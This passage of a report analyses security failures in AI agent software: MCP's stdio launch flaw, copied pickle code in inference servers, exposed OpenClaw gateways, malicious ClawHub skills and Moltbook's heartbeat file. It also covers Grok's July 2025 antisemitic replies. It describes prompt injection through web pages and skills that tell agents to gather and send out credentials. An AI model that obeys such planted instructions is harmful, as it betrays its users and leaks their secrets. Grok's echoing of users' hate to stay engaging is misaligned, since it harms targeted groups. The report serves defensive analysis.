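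The Hacker News reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, another tool for building agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure. That flaw was easier to exploit than LangChain's because it let strangers run code without logging in, so 20 hours is not a good estimate for LangChain. But the attacks show that some attackers watch for new advisories about agent software. The December disclosure therefore raised the risk to every unpatched LangChain installation at the same time, as with LiteLLM's published fixes.

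Some of those installations probably stayed unpatched for a long time. LangChain, like LiteLLM, may be present only because another package installed it, as Tokarev notes, so an organisation may not realise that the advisory applies to its systems. Red Hat, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, still had its tracking entry for the May flaw marked as new on 8 July, according to its *CVE-2026-44843 langchain* (2026). This is only weak evidence of a delay, since a team can work on a flaw without changing its status.

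### Ordinary faults

Many failures in agent frameworks involve no attacker. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected every issue that users posted on GitHub for LangChain, LangGraph and three other frameworks between January 2023 and March 2026. Five experts removed unclear and irrelevant posts, leaving 5,669 bug reports. The largest group of causes mentioned in the study's summary, at 25.6%, concerned APIs, the interfaces through which pieces of software call one another. APIs, configuration, parsing and serialization caused a larger share of the bugs than they do in frameworks used to train neural networks.

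In 76% of the reports, the main symptom was incorrect functionality, meaning that the software did the wrong thing. Such a fault can be harder to spot than a crash. A parser, for example, turns a model's reply into something the software can act on. If it drops the decimal point from "order 0.5 litres", the laboratory will get five litres even though the model made no mistake. Changing the model may help with this kind of fault, unlike the serialization flaw, because another model might write the quantity in a form the parser handles correctly.

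These percentages describe bug reports, and nobody knows what share of all agent failures those reports represent. Zhu and colleagues left out security advisories that did not describe an observed failure, so the study provides little evidence about flaws like LangGrinch. They also counted some problems that users had caused by calling the framework incorrectly. More than half of the posts they started with were about LangChain, so the results may reflect its particular weaknesses. However, they usually kept multiple reports of the same bug, which gives more weight to faults that many developers encountered.

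*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in 8,710 developer discussions from 1,575 agent projects. Trouble ending a task, including agents stuck in endless loops, accounted for 25.6% of the difficulties. Performance problems such as lost conversation history made up another 25%, and problems with tools 14%. Discussions are weaker evidence than confirmed bugs, and the model may be partly responsible for an endless loop.

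Wang and colleagues also found that most developers combine several frameworks, so an agent can inherit flaws from each of them. Conflicts between software versions affected more than 23% of the projects. Developers who have got several frameworks working together may therefore put off a security update, because changing one version could break the others.

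## MCP's local launch setting and other unsafe code copied between projects

Installing the patched langchain-core removed the December flaw because the faulty code was in that one package. A mistake is harder to remove when many developers have made it in their own programs. In April 2026 the security company OX Security described such a mistake in software that uses MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.

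### How MCP starts a local tool

MCP connects a client in the agent's scaffold to a server, a program that offers tools. The client gets the tools' descriptions from the server and forwards the model's requests to it. If the server is on another machine, the two usually communicate over HTTP.

MCP has a simpler method, called stdio (standard input and output), for a server on the same machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts and controls the server as a subprocess, writes messages to the server's input and reads replies from its output, one message per line.

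The client needs a command to launch the server. Suppose the chemistry laboratory's programmer has written a small MCP server that searches the stock list. His configuration names a program, python, and the file it should run, inventory.py. MCP's official software development kit (SDK) runs that command, and the agent can then check how much solvent is left.

The SDK will run any other command too. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of "rm -rf /", an instruction to delete everything on a Linux machine. This does not start an MCP server, so the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command. This is dangerous if the laboratory puts up a web page where other people can add tools, and the page passes whatever they type to the SDK. There is no danger while the programmer writes the configuration himself, since he can already run any command on that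 machine.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. They assumed the fault was in LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher uses, but found that the adapter passed the command unchanged to the underlying SDK. The official SDKs for other programming languages behave the same way, so a developer can't avoid the risk by choosing a different language.

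### The products that passed the command on

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which first appeared on 15 April 2026, lists 12 products with vulnerability numbers.

| Product | Number | How an attacker could supply a command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web interface without a login, or a malicious web page |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface without a login |
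| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web interface without a login |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web interface without a login |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request without a login |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface with a login, but anyone could register |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Web interface with a login |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Configuration request with a valid key |
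| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Extra arguments to a permitted program |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Extra arguments to a permitted program |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection from a web page |

The advisory also covers Langflow and Letta, which had no CVE numbers, and three products it does not name. Anyone could get a Langflow session token from a public address and use it to add an MCP server. OX Security reported this on 11 January, and the maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March. Letta's web page offered only remote connections, but the code behind it still accepted stdio. The researchers altered a request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production servers. In all, they ran commands on six live services.

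Flowise and Upsonic had anticipated the danger and allowed only certain programs, such as python and npx. But npx, which runs JavaScript packages, also runs any command given after its -c option. The researchers put their command there, and it got past the filter.

In most of these products, the language model is not involved in the attack, because the command arrives through a form or a network request. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. If the model followed an instruction hidden in a web page, it could add an entry to that file, and Windsurf would run the new command without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness, but they required some form of user approval first.

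Other researchers had already reported vulnerabilities in MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), LibreChat (CVE-2026-22252), WeKnora (CVE-2026-22688), Cursor (CVE-2025-54136) and the package create-mcp-server-stdio (CVE-2025-54994). OX Security regards these as the same underlying problem, but the earlier researchers had treated each as a separate bug. A maintainer who saw only the LibreChat report would have had little reason to check WeKnora.

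In April, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* listed ten of the products. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had released patches and Upsonic had added a warning. The other six entries said only that the company had reported the flaw. (The list gives Jaaz and Bisheng the same number, apparently by mistake.)

### How many servers are exposed

OX Security put the scale of the problem at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Its advisory, technical article and summary do not explain how it reached the 200,000 figure. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, OX Security's guide for security managers, gives the figure as "200K+ exposed servers", making it a minimum instead of a maximum.

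The download figure has the same problems as those for LiteLLM and LangChain, and it also counts many programs that may never accept a command from an outsider. The 915 Langflow installations that the researchers found on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, are firmer evidence, although outsiders can't necessarily use every installation they can reach. The security company Intruder found more than 300 Langflow installations on the internet, and only 25 of them had no authentication. It also found over 2,650 Flowise installations, of which 92 exposed their workflows and prompts. Intruder may have used a stricter test than OX Security, which counted a Langflow installation as open if a stranger could get a session token.

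Several companies have scanned the internet for MCP servers. The servers they found communicate over HTTP, so the scans measure a different weakness from the stdio problem. A stranger who reaches one of these servers may be able to use its tools, for example to search a customer database, even if he can't make it launch a program.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April 2026, and more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Censys only started scanning for them on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. OX Security's estimate of 7,000 servers is of a similar order of magnitude. If those are also servers that were simply reachable, we can infer little from the estimate about how many would run a stranger's command.

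Earlier scans found far fewer servers. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* gives a July 2025 count of 492, all without client authentication or encryption. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 with no authorisation controls, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. These counts can't be used to measure growth, because Trend Micro and Bitsight counted unprotected servers while Censys counted all the servers it could reach.

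The share of servers that require a login is more informative than the total. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who asked. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Exposed MCP Servers Threaten Sensitive Data* (ThreatCluster, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Wiz found at least one exposed MCP server in one in six cloud environments, and that 70% of the exposed servers gave anonymous callers the full list of tools.

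Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers without authentication, some at Fortune 500 companies, that exposed employees' personal data or offered operations that write and delete records in production systems. One reason is that MCP recommends a standard login method but does not require it, so thousands of developers who implement only the required parts of the protocol will produce working servers with no login. A publicly visible list of tools does not by itself show that a server is unsafe, because outsiders may be unable to run the tools or the owner may want them to be public.

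### Is the launch behaviour a flaw?

OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the SDK. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. According to ITPro, Anthropic said the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for Claude Code, where the user has to approve an edit to the configuration file, but it doesn't fit Langflow, where the server's owner never sees the request and has nothing to approve.

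A more general argument for leaving the SDK alone is that the stdio function exists to start programs, so it has to accept a command. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, stdio is "not inherently vulnerable". A client that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command, including its arguments, and wait for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that stdio is not a sandbox, meaning it does not limit what a program can do. On this view, the fault lies in an application that lets strangers choose the command.

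LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) explains that the defenders want MCP to remain a universal standard that does not restrict what developers can run, and that LangChain holds application developers responsible for checking input. Some other vendors replied that they ran the commands inside a sandbox. OX Security accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data, but said an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* (Smimite) calls the report worth reading but says its headline suggests a broader finding than the technical one. That criticism is fair, because the headline figures suggest that every installation of the SDK is open to attack, when the attack also needs an application that passes on untrusted input.

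OX Security's best argument is that nobody can expect tens of thousands of developers to find and fix the same problem separately, when one change to the SDK would reach all of them. Counting the five earlier reports, developers of at least 17 products or packages let untrusted input reach the launch command, which supports this argument and suggests that the interface makes the mistake easy. MCP's trust model also assumes that users know what they are launching, but nine of 11 online directories of MCP servers accepted a malicious test server that OX Security submitted.

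Some of the proposed changes would help much more than others. A list of permitted programs in the SDK would do little, because it would have to include python and npx, and either can run almost anything, as the researchers' attack on Flowise showed. A list of complete commands, with the arguments fixed in advance, would be much safer but would hinder tools whose users need to add new servers. OX Security also suggested a setting called allow_unsafe_command_execution, which developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. This would not stop an attack on a program that had the setting on, but it would warn each developer as they wrote the risky line. It would also break existing programs until somebody edited them.

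Anthropic is right that the SDK does what its specification describes and that each application could have prevented its own flaw. The developers of each application therefore made the error in their product, but the applications may not be where a repair would do the most good. In reliability terms, the unchecked input in each application is the root cause, and the SDK is the coupling factor.

In a later update to its security guidance, Anthropic said that developers should use stdio adapters with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so Anthropic is no longer the only organisation involved.

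### LiteLLM's login requirement

LiteLLM accepted that it had a flaw but disputed how easily outsiders could use it. The product let users add MCP servers and passed the command they entered to the SDK. LiteLLM's statement on CVE-2026-30623 says all the affected functions were behind its login, so an attacker needed a valid key. OX Security's advisory also describes the flaw as requiring authentication.

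Someone who reads only the official record could easily think that an attacker doesn't need to log in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, a score that normally means no login is necessary, and the description doesn't mention one. The login requirement matters to an operator deciding what to patch first, because the flaw was much less urgent for a gateway whose keys belonged to three trusted engineers than for one that gave a key to every employee.

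LiteLLM's fix, in version 1.83.7, accepts only seven launch programs unless the operator adds others. It checks the program again at launch, in case an old configuration contains a forbidden one. It also allows only administrators to use the functions that test a server before saving it. This last change is probably the most useful, since the seven permitted programs include python and npx, and LiteLLM describes checking the program's name but not its arguments.

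OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the entry for the vulnerability in the test functions, lists versions from 1.74.2 until the fix as affected, including 1.82.6, which operators had pinned to escape the March malware. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers can combine this flaw with one in Starlette, a Python web library, to run commands without logging in. Outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that used the combination. Wiz warns that any tool that tests an MCP configuration by launching it has the same basic weakness if an attacker can reach the test.

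### ShadowMQ: the same lines in several projects

With MCP, the applications all call one SDK. Developers can also copy code from another project into their own, which leaves no connection between the two projects.

Some software for running models contains code copied in this way. An organisation that hosts its own models needs an inference server, which loads a model and answers requests sent to it. The chemistry laboratory might run three models from different makers on vLLM, a popular open-source inference server. An attacker who took over that server could steal the prompts sent to any of the three.

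Large inference servers divide their work among several processes, which exchange messages. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack read these messages with recv_pyobj, a function in the Python version of the messaging library ZeroMQ. This function uses pickle to rebuild a Python object from each message. Pickle can execute code while it rebuilds an object, so it is safe only for data from a trusted source. Llama Stack accepted messages over the network without checking the sender, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on the server.

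Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format, in October 2024. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how Oligo then found almost the same vulnerable code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

Lumelsky concludes that the flaw spread because one project copied another. The evidence supports this for SGLang and Modular, but he gives no similar proof that NVIDIA copied from Meta. The Hacker News (2025) is more cautious, saying that Oligo found direct copying in at least a few cases. The other developers may have picked the same convenient function on their own, since its documentation, Lumelsky says, rarely warned of the danger. If so, part of ShadowMQ resembles the MCP case, in which separate teams misused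 one interface.

### Why the copies stay vulnerable

When a program lists vLLM as a dependency, an installer can update vLLM, and a security scanner can compare the installed version with published warnings. A file copied from vLLM into SGLang isn't listed as a dependency. An advisory for vLLM covers only vLLM, so someone who runs only SGLang would conclude that it doesn't apply to them. A scanner won't find a vulnerable version of vLLM on their machine either, because vLLM isn't installed.

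Someone therefore has to find each copy, work out whether the changes made since copying affect the flaw, and write a new fix. The projects that responded to Oligo made different changes, none of which could change SGLang's code. NVIDIA made its software check a code that proves a message came from someone with the right secret key. Modular replaced pickle with another format, msgpack. vLLM changed its default to its newer engine, which did not have the flaw. Lumelsky calls this a fix, but The Hacker News describes the old engine's flaw as unfixed, so an installation that still used the old engine would have remained at risk.

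Oligo disclosed the vLLM flaw in May 2025, seven months after Meta's patch. In November 2025, 13 months after that patch, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Sarathi-Serve had none. In Oligo's account, neither the SGLang flaw nor the Sarathi-Serve flaw had a CVE number, so a scanner that relied on those numbers would have missed both. SGLang's list of adopters included xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS, although it does not show who used the vulnerable feature or allowed outsiders to reach it.

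Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable models.

Copying code, like pinning a package, keeps out malicious releases of the original project. But a scanner can look up a pinned package by its name and version number, whereas someone has to search the code itself to find copies of an unsafe function, as Oligo did.

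MCP's maintainers have a procedure for the same problem among their own SDKs, which often implement a feature the same way in different languages. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, and they try to publish all the fixes together. They can do this because they know which SDKs are official, whereas vLLM's maintainers have no list of everyone who has copied their files.

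## OpenClaw: default settings and add-ons repeated across many installations

People copy settings as well as code, even if they aren't programmers. In the first weeks of 2026, tens of thousands of people installed OpenClaw, a personal agent, and exposed it to the internet, many of them in the same few ways.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read email, edit files and run commands. Users choose which model provider to connect it to, so two installations may use different models but share almost everything else. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and was called OpenClaw by the end of that week. Researchers later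 used the old names to help work out how old an installation was.

### How private control panels became public

Cruz's Bitsight blog post, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes a two-step setup in which the user installs the program and then connects it to a model provider. A central process, which OpenClaw calls the Gateway, then provides a control panel as a web page on port 18789. Unlike LiteLLM, the Gateway runs the whole agent.

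The setup program asks where the Gateway should accept connections from. The default, loopback, allows connections only from the same machine. The LAN option allows them from every network the machine is connected to, which for a rented server usually includes the internet. A third option uses Tailscale, a private network for the user's own devices. People who kept the default on a laptop were not exposed, but many people rented a server, often on the advice of online influencers, and wanted to open the panel from anywhere.

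If users chose LAN, the panel refused to connect and displayed an error message. The message named a setting, allowInsecureAuth, that would remove the error by turning off a check on the user's device. The Gateway still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

Other users put the Gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same machine. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that strangers could get into these installations without a password, because OpenClaw approved local connections automatically and every request from the proxy looked local. O'Reilly obtained an Anthropic key, Telegram and Slack credentials, and users' conversations. Automatic approval was reasonable on a laptop, but it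 made every installation behind an ordinary proxy fail in the same way.

Docker users had another reason to choose LAN. Inside a container, loopback refers to the container itself, so nothing outside can reach a Gateway that listens only on loopback. OpenClaw's Docker instructions suggested the LAN setting as one solution. This probably explains why sources disagree about the defaults. Techzine, reporting on research by the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote that OpenClaw automatically listens on all network interfaces. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), which compared the company's claims with OpenClaw's code, found that this was true of the supplied Docker configuration but not of an ordinary installation. It also found that the February version would not start on an outside address without a password or token.

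Hosting templates repeated the less safe choices. The quick-start code from E2B, a company that rents out temporary machines for agents, selects LAN and turns off the device checks. If the customer has not supplied a token, it uses "my-gateway-token". Customers who keep this default share a published password, which an attacker can try on all of their installations. A tutorial from Datawhale keeps the loopback setting but gives "your-gateway-password" as the token, which becomes a risk only if a reader leaves it unchanged and later switches to LAN.

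It is hard to say how much of the exposure came from defaults and templates. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of problems reported by OpenClaw users and researchers, classed 35.3% of the weaknesses as access failures, the largest category, but this category combines permissive defaults with weak passwords and agents that exceeded their permissions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, does attribute most of their exposure to templates and framework defaults.

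### Reachable and exploitable installations

MITRE (2026) records that a researcher had found hundreds of open control panels by 25 January. Three days later, Modat examined 1,487 machines that were announcing an OpenClaw installation through mDNS, a protocol that devices use to find each other on a local network, and could reach the panels of only 88. Broader scans soon produced much larger numbers. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports another count from the end of March.

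| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Search for the panel's page title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily scans of port 18789, added together | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Browser icons, certificates and domain names | 40,214 |
| Reported 12 February | Mynavi News | Search on Shodan | 4,765 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | Responses to a probe of the application | 63,070 |

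These figures were counted in different ways, so they do not form a trend. Cruz's total includes machines that were online for a single day, while Censys counted those it could see at one time. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, and its live count later passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. CyberDesserts says that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February. The two Censys figures show it almost tripling between the end of January and the end of March, though it may have peaked higher in between. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 installations facing the internet in late March, eight times the Censys figure, so the two almost certainly counted different things.

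Censys found that most of the control panels it could load still required a token to use. An attacker would need to guess the token, find an installation behind a badly configured proxy, or exploit a flaw in the software.

Estimates of how many installations had such a flaw differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard considered 63% of installations vulnerable and 12,812 of 40,214 (32%) open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives that second share as 35.4%, perhaps because its count kept changing. ASTELD's sources considered about 15,000 directly exploitable, or 3% of their much larger total.

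SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches. This is weak evidence that attackers had broken into OpenClaw, since a rented server's address may have been linked to a breach while a previous customer was using it. But attackers were looking for installations. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the Gateway.

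The installations were concentrated at a few hosting companies, with 45% on Alibaba Cloud in SecurityScorecard's data. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* takes this as a sign that people were repeating the same insecure setup. That may be true, but cheap and popular hosts would have a large share even if customers had made mistakes independently.

### CVE-2026-25253

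The best-known OpenClaw vulnerability of this period also affected people who kept their Gateway private. The control panel accepted a web address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the user's stored token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that an attacker could set up a server to collect the token, then persuade a user to click a link or visit a malicious page. With the token, the attacker could connect to the user's Gateway, loosen its restrictions and run commands. The loopback setting gave no protection because the connection started in the user's browser.

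The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fix, version 2026.1.29, to 30 January. The public record of the flaw appeared on 1 February (GCVE, 2026). In that record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that demonstration code existed but that attackers could not easily automate the whole attack, presumably because somebody had to open the link.

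Many users were slow to update. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the exposed panels still had one of the old names, and according to the independent analysis of its report, versions with those names were older than the fix. If that share applies to all 40,214 installations, about 31,000 had the flaw, more than twice as many as SecurityScorecard counted as open to remote code execution. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations rise after the name changed to OpenClaw and could not explain why people were still installing an outdated version.

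*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) tried to measure the flaw's reach by scanning the internet for OpenClaw panels. A scan is a poor measure of reach because it misses private installations, which were just as vulnerable, and includes public ones whose owners never opened a malicious link.

Installations needed more than one update. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day, though the number partly reflects how many researchers were examining the software.

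### New defaults

The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run the Gateway with no authentication. By October 2026, the setup program was creating a token even for private installations, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. The Gateway also rejected blank tokens and example tokens from published instructions. Its security check warned about passwords and tokens shorter than 24 characters but did not block them.

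The developers also fixed the proxy problem. The Gateway no longer treats a request as local if it shows signs of having come through a proxy, and it refuses requests from any proxy the owner has not configured. The setting in E2B's template that used to turn off device checks now has no effect. This fix is better than a warning in the manual because it also protects people who copy an old template, provided they install a recent version.

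Docker containers still accept outside connections by default. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this a deliberate exception and tells users to require authentication. The Gateway will not start on an outside address without authentication, although the documentation still mentions a mode that omits it for some private setups.

In September 2026, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and that OpenClaw had fixed all that required action. Several arose because the program checked a permission at the start of a task and then did something the check had not covered.

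### Skills from one registry

OpenClaw users can add abilities by installing skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file, which contains a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts. When the agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into the model's input and carries them out with its own permissions. A skill's author can therefore hide an attack in a script or write it as one of the instructions.

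Most OpenClaw users got their skills from a public registry called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that in early February anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish there.

The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 that were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them included instructions for users to first install another program, which was really Atomic Stealer, malware for Apple computers. These skills had ordinary names such as youtube-summarize-pro. Other skills in the same campaign, known as ClawHavoc, installed malware on Windows. The attackers collected model providers' keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Some skills also included instructions for the agent itself to find credentials in their default folders and send them off the machine. Default folders help attackers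 in the same way as default passwords, because one set of instructions works on many machines.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, including 677 to one account. A user who installed a wallet tracker, a video summariser and a PDF tool might not have realised that all three could come from the same account. The attackers had also inflated the skills' download counts and ratings, making them look more widely trusted than they were.

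Estimates of how common malicious skills were depend heavily on the date and the definition. Koi (2026) raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, but the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the share fell from 12% to about 8%. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of 17% for the first few weeks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim from Cisco that just over 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, which doesn't fit Koi's total. *SKILLLITE* also describes a much stricter study, which collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites a study that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, but these may result from carelessness rather than malice.

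ClawHub now screens skills before listing them, using three scanners described in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, a second scanner looks for suspicious patterns in the code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would have an agent do. A language model then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious based on the results. On 31 May, it classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say these verdicts do not measure how many skills are really malicious.

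The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one. Koc and colleagues argue that disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different dangers. That is convincing for the 206 skills called malicious, of which VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But GPT-5.5 made 99.6% of the final verdicts, so the decisions are less diverse than the evidence. If certain wording misleads GPT-5.5, the same mistake can let a bad skill through to every ClawHub user.

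*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), an independent study, had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills and found that scanners caught only 21.67% to 61.06% of those the reviewers thought needed a closer look, depending on the scanner. These figures don't show how much malware gets through, because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and "needs a closer look" is a broader category than "malicious". User feedback didn't make up for what the scanners missed, since about 78% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had no stars and no comments.

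### Moltbook's periodic instructions

A registry can inspect a skill before people install it, but that inspection doesn't cover instructions the agent fetches later. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January, used a skill that directed agents to keep fetching new instructions after installation.

OpenClaw's Heartbeat feature wakes the agent at intervals to go through a list of tasks in a file. Simon Willison, a software developer, published the part of Moltbook's skill that told agents to add a task to this list, which was to fetch the file heartbeat.md from moltbook.com every four hours or more and follow it. This prompted agents to visit the site, read posts and reply. Willison warned that a mechanism to "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" was safe only if the site's owner stayed honest and nobody else broke in.

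Anyone who could edit that file could have sent new instructions to every subscribed agent that was still running, and most would have read them within about four hours. Unlike LiteLLM users, these users could not pin a safe version, because their agents always fetched the site's current version. Scanning the skill could not solve the problem either, because the skill contained only the file's address. ClawHub's scanner did warn users that the site's operator could alter what their agents did by changing the hosted documents. Another ClawHub skill, *AyliFox Agent*, repeated Moltbook's instructions but shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

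Willison and ClawHub were describing a risk, not an attack that had happened. The number of agents affected is also unclear. A professor quoted by Fortune (2026) spoke of 770,000 agents on Moltbook, but the security company Tenable pointed out that real agents were hard to distinguish from spam programs and people pretending to be agents.

The models might have refused some malicious instructions, and different models might have refused different ones. A Tenable researcher had minimal success with posts asking agents to share information and run a command. But those were ordinary posts from a stranger, whereas the agents' own task lists included an instruction to follow the heartbeat file. The agents would probably have obeyed that file more readily, especially if the new instruction looked harmless.

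## Shared system prompts and instruction files: Grok and Claude Code

Whoever controlled Moltbook's heartbeat file could have changed the behaviour of many agents at once, though there is no sign that anyone misused it. Something similar had already happened by accident in July 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok replies publicly when users mention @grok in a thread. Each reply comes from a new run of the model, but xAI gives every run the same standing instructions.

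### Grok's three lines

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI apologised and blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI said an outdated instruction had accidentally been included in the system prompt.

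xAI used ablation to find the wording responsible, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. It posted the result from Grok's account, and Willison (2025) reproduces the post. xAI attributed the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the original post already contained.

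None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the second and third could appear in the prompt of almost any conversational product. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The harm therefore depended on the thread, and testing the prompt on harmless posts, such as ones about gardening, would probably have produced pleasant replies.

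xAI deleted some of the posts, took the bot offline for a time and changed its public system prompts, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The public prompts are one reason to doubt that the three lines were the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had published a new instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction is not among the three. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed.

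xAI's explanation can be right about what changed and still incomplete about the cause. Ablation can show that Grok would not have written the replies without those lines, but not that another company's model would have written them too. To find that out, somebody would have to give other models the same lines and the same threads. Whatever part the weights played, though, xAI could turn the behaviour on and off by editing text.

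### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code's problems were much milder than Grok's, and Anthropic described them in more detail. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints that the coding agent had got worse, the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
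|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
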